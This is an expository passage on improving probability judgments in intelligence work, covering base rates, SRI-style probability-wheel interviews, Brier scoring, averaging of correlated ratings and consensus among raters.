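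Adding detail to a story should lower its probability, because more of it has to be true, but can also make it more persuasive. Staël von Holstein and Matheson warn that people judge a scenario by how coherent it seems, even when it depends on several unlikely steps. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball gave German intelligence an elaborate account of mobile weapons laboratories, and *From Unreliable Sources* suggests that German and American services believed it partly because it was so elaborate, although nobody had corroborated it. A form that separated "Iraq has such weapons" from "Iraq makes them in mobile laboratories" would have required analysts to give two probabilities, with the second no higher than the first.

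### Stating the base rate

Staël von Holstein and Matheson divide an expert's knowledge into general information, about similar cases, and specific information, about the case at hand. They think giving too little weight to general information may be the most important error in intuitive judgment. In one of their examples, a company had good reasons to expect high demand for a new product. It changed its forecast to low demand after a slightly unfavorable market test, although similar tests had been poor predictors in the past.

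One remedy is for the interviewer to ask experts what they would have estimated before the specific information arrived. The expert names a class of similar cases and its average, then decides how far the new information justifies departing from it. If such information predicts outcomes poorly, the estimate should stay close to the average. If the expert can't think of a class of similar cases, the interviewer can ask what a less informed colleague would estimate.

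The service could go further and print a base rate on the intelligence rating form. The two officers who rated the same informant's warning at 31 and 80 percent, because they assumed different base rates, would both have written 31 if they had started from a printed base rate of 10 percent. Officers who disagreed about the informant would still give different ratings, but the gap would be smaller. An officer who thought the warning only doubled the odds would write 18 percent.

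Choosing the class of cases for the base rate still takes judgment. Attacks on this camp might have come on one day in a hundred, but on one day in ten at camps where the enemy had recently moved up bridging equipment. The same warning gives a 4 percent chance of attack with the first base rate and 31 percent with the second. Printing one of these base rates would make the officers agree without showing that it was the right one. Officers should therefore be free to use a different base rate, as long as they record it and their reasons. A reviewer could then see whether two officers disagreed about the report or about how likely an attack was before the report arrived.

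There is little evidence that stating a base rate would improve accuracy in intelligence work. The Bayesian technique that Karvetski and colleagues tested didn't make people more accurate. The stronger argument for stating a base rate is that it removes a difference in assumptions that would otherwise look like a disagreement about the evidence.

### Interviewing the rater

Officers who agree about the claim and the base rate may still use the scale differently, or give a different answer next week. To address this, Staël von Holstein and Matheson propose an interview in five phases. The interviewer first explains the purpose and looks for any motive the expert might have to bias the answer, then defines the quantity, then gets the expert to think through the relevant evidence. The expert gives probabilities only in the fourth phase. In the last phase, the interviewer checks whether the probabilities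 are consistent and whether the expert really believes them.

In SRI's experience, most people find it hard to produce a probability directly, so the interviewer uses a wheel with an orange sector and a blue one. To judge whether a report is true, the officer chooses between betting that it is and betting that a pointer will stop on orange when the wheel spins. Both bets have the same prize. The interviewer begins with an orange sector that is much too small, then tries one that is much too large, and narrows the gap until the officer doesn't care which bet he gets. If this happens when the wheel is 70 percent orange, his probability that the report is true is 70 percent.

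The wheel also shows the chance that the report is false, as the blue sector. This may help officers who drift toward 50 percent. Staël von Holstein and Matheson say that people naturally start at "fifty-fifty" and don't move far enough from it, and they suggest having the expert describe how each outcome could come about. They also ask experts to look back from an imagined future. An officer who is sure of an attack might be told that it is now May 13 and nothing happened, and asked to explain why. Staël von Holstein and Matheson say that people find this fairly easy and that it brings out unstated assumptions.

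The wheel is less useful below 10 percent or above 90, where one of the sectors is too thin to judge. Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer to break a rare event into steps. If there is a 10 percent chance that an army mobilizes, a 30 percent chance that it then crosses the border, and a 20 percent chance that it then reaches the capital, the probability of all three is 0.6 percent. Small probabilities are hard even for specialists to get right. The manual puts the chance of a royal flush in poker at roughly 1 in 65,000, but it is about 1 in 650,000 for five cards dealt from a full deck.

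The manual includes a sample interview, closely modeled on a real one, with a marketing man who is forecasting sales of a new machine. He has a reputation for beating his forecasts, which he achieves by setting them low, and he also wants management to approve the project. He first gives a 10 percent chance of selling more than 3,000 machines. Later, using the wheel, he gives a 5 percent chance of selling more than 2,500. These can't both be right, because sales above 3,000 are also above 2,500. A form with one box would have recorded whichever number he gave, and the conflict would not have shown. The interviewer, who has been plotting the answers out of his sight, points out the conflict, and the man lowers the first figure to less than 5 percent.

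But the interviewer also told him which of the two answers was probably wrong, and another interviewer might have steered him differently. The case for the method rests largely on SRI's experience as consultants. A good test would have two interviewers question the same officer separately, then repeat the interviews a few weeks later.

A typical interview takes 30 to 90 minutes, too long to do for every message from the field. The US Army's laboratory had already concluded that officers had no time for a flow chart. Interviews make more sense for the few judgments on which a major decision depends. For routine reports, a service could borrow the quickest part of the method and ask for the same judgment in two ways, for example the chance that the report is true and, further down the page, the chance that it is false. The two answers should add up to 100. This check would have helped the analysts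 whose answers about four tribes added up to 165.

### Feedback and scores

Suppose one officer writes 90 percent for reports that turn out to be true 75 percent of the time, while another writes 75 percent for the same reports. They may hold the same belief but use the scale differently. If the first officer learns how often the reports he rated at 90 percent were true and starts writing 75, the two will agree more and the ratings will be more accurate.

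Staël von Holstein and Matheson think training should consist essentially of feedback on past estimates. Most experts make too few checkable forecasts at work to learn from them, so the trainer asks questions with known answers, such as how much whiskey the United States legally produced in 1970. They think it makes no difference whether the questions come from an almanac or from the expert's own field, but this is doubtful for intelligence officers, because almanac questions won't teach them how often informants lie. Their course should also include old reports that the service has since confirmed or disproved.

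A supervisor could instead correct the numbers. If events that an officer rates at 20 percent happen 35 percent of the time, the supervisor could change each 20 to 35 before sending it on. Staël von Holstein and Matheson prefer training, partly because experts object when someone else changes their judgments. A correction may also go out of date, especially if the officer hears about it and starts adjusting his numbers himself.

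The forecasting tournaments provide better evidence for training than the manual does, since Satopää and colleagues found that training improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. But those forecasters answered many questions whose outcomes were later known, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency's courses in the 1970s had no consistent follow-up of that kind.

The usual way of keeping track is the Brier score, the average of the squared-error penalties described earlier:

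$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the officer gave to report $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. Zero is a perfect score, and writing 50 percent every time earns .25. (Some versions add up the penalties for both outcomes, which doubles the score.) Suppose two officers rate the same four reports:

| Report | First officer | Penalty | Second officer | Penalty |
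|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 90% | .01 | 70% | .09 |
| True | 70% | .09 | 60% | .16 |
| False | 60% | .36 | 40% | .16 |
| False | 20% | .04 | 30% | .09 |
| Average | | .125 | | .125 |

The two officers have the same score, though their ratings differed by 10 or 20 points on every report. The first gave bolder ratings, which helped him on three reports and hurt him badly on the other. So giving officers only their scores won't necessarily bring their ratings closer together. They also need to see which kinds of report they overrate, and it takes many more than four reports to show that.

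Staël von Holstein and Matheson doubt that a scoring rule can do much about dishonest estimates, because an organization's unofficial rewards are usually much stronger. An officer whose colonel wants to hear that the camp is safe has more to gain from pleasing the colonel than from a score of .12. The same problem probably affects the verbal grades. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, Irwin and Mandel suggested that B2 is so common because it makes information look valuable without making the officer look overconfident. If so, switching to numbers alone might just lead officers to choose 75 as often as they now choose B2.

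The service also has to find out which reports were true, and the ones it can check may not be typical. A warning of an attack might lead a commander to reinforce the camp, and the enemy might then call the attack off. The officer who rated the report 90 percent would get a bad score even though the warning was good. It would be fairer to score the claim that the enemy had planned an attack, but checking that claim would require capturing the plans.

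### Averaging independent ratings

Even careful, well-trained officers will sometimes disagree, and a service can reduce the effect by asking several of them and taking the average. If each officer's error has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and the errors of any two officers have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ ratings has an error with a standard deviation of

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(n-1)\rho}{n}}.$$

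For a standard deviation of .15 and three officers with independent errors, this gives $.15/\sqrt{3} \approx .087$. But officers who read the same report and took the same course will make some of the same mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of .3, the result is

$$.15\sqrt{\frac{1+2\times.3}{3}} \approx .11.$$

With that correlation, even an unlimited number of officers would only reduce the error to .08, so three officers with independent errors are nearly as good as an unlimited number with correlated ones. This assumes that the errors are as often too high as too low. If every officer overrates a certain kind of informant, the average rating for those informants will also be too high. When researchers averaged all 50 of the analysts' adjusted answers to the tribe problem, the result was still off by 9 points.

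Estimates from different people can easily fail to be independent. At the end of SRI's sample interview, the marketing man asks the interviewer to get his boss's estimate as well. The interviewer replies that the boss plans to rely almost entirely on the marketing man's estimate. Averaging the two would count one opinion twice, much as an analyst does when treating an informant who only repeats another as a separate source.

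An average can also be too cautious. In the earlier example, one officer knew the informants and the other knew the terrain. When both rated a report at 70 percent, their average was also 70, but 75 percent of those reports turned out to be true. Averaging works best for reducing noise. Officers who know different things should also tell each other what they know, after each has written down a number.

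The best evidence on combining ratings under the US standards concerns numerical ratings of the quality of written reports, which are not probabilities that anything is true. Because services often can't find out whether a judgment was correct, they also grade how well analysts reasoned. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) lists this as one of three methods they have used, along with checking accuracy and asking whether the analysis made a difference to a decision-maker, and finds none of them perfect. US evaluators use a scale based on the ICD 203 standards, which cover such things as describing sources properly and arguing logically. For most of the standards, they rate the report poor, fair, good or excellent.

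*The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound* (Van Gelder, 2019) discusses an experiment by Marcoci and colleagues (2019) on whether people apply the ODNI scale consistently. Fifteen raters, all with graduate training in the arts or humanities, scored 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. They first had two hours of training, in which they compared their ratings and agreed on how to interpret the standards. The researchers measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and near 0 when their scores are unrelated. It was only .37 for single raters, .61 for the average scores of three raters, and .90 for the average scores of all fifteen.

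When the researchers combined the raters' scores, the differences between raters partly canceled out, although the individual raters agreed no more than before. The formula for group averages in Meeland and Rhyne's study predicts .63 for three raters from the .37 for one. Combining probabilities should have a similar effect, but the experiment can't show how far apart officers' probabilities would be to begin with.

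The study also suggests that agreement depends on the questions raters are asked. Raters agreed very poorly on the standard for using charts and other visual material. When the researchers dropped it, agreement for three raters rose from .61 to .76, about as much as doubling the number of raters would have raised it. The raters also complained that some standards covered several things at once. Clearer questions may therefore be a cheaper way to improve agreement than more raters.

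### When agreement is the goal

The official procedure for the ICD 203 scale differs from the one in the experiment. Van Gelder explains that two raters discuss a report and can agree on a joint evaluation, which a third rater then checks. Nobody outside the agencies knows how consistent the results are. The discussion might correct mistakes, for example if one rater noticed a source that the other had missed, but the joint evaluation might also just reflect the view of the more stubborn rater.

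Staël von Holstein and Matheson favor discussion, provided each expert has first thought the problem through and given an individual estimate. They had also tried the Delphi method, in which experts see one another's estimates anonymously and revise their own over several rounds. The estimates usually moved closer together, but Staël von Holstein and Matheson preferred meetings, where people could find out exactly what they disagreed about and a moderator could restrain the strongest personalities if necessary. Their evidence was that participants felt they had gained more from discussion, which doesn't show that their estimates became more accurate.

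Averaging can also improve agreement more than accuracy. Suppose two panels each have three officers, and all six officers' errors have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of .3. The typical gap between two single officers is about 18 points, while the gap between the two panels' averages is about 10, a drop of 42 percent. The typical error falls only from 15 points to 11, or 27 percent, because averaging doesn't remove the mistakes that all six officers share, and those mistakes don't add to the gap between the panels.

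Forced consensus is worse. Three officers might privately rate a report at 45, 60 and 75 percent, and their colonel, who thinks 75, might tell them to agree on a figure before they send it. If they give in to him, the commander receives 75 percent with three signatures and no record of the disagreement, and will probably trust it more than three different numbers. But if officers always settle on the colonel's figure, and he is no better a judge than the others, the typical error is 15 points, the same as if nobody had asked the other two.
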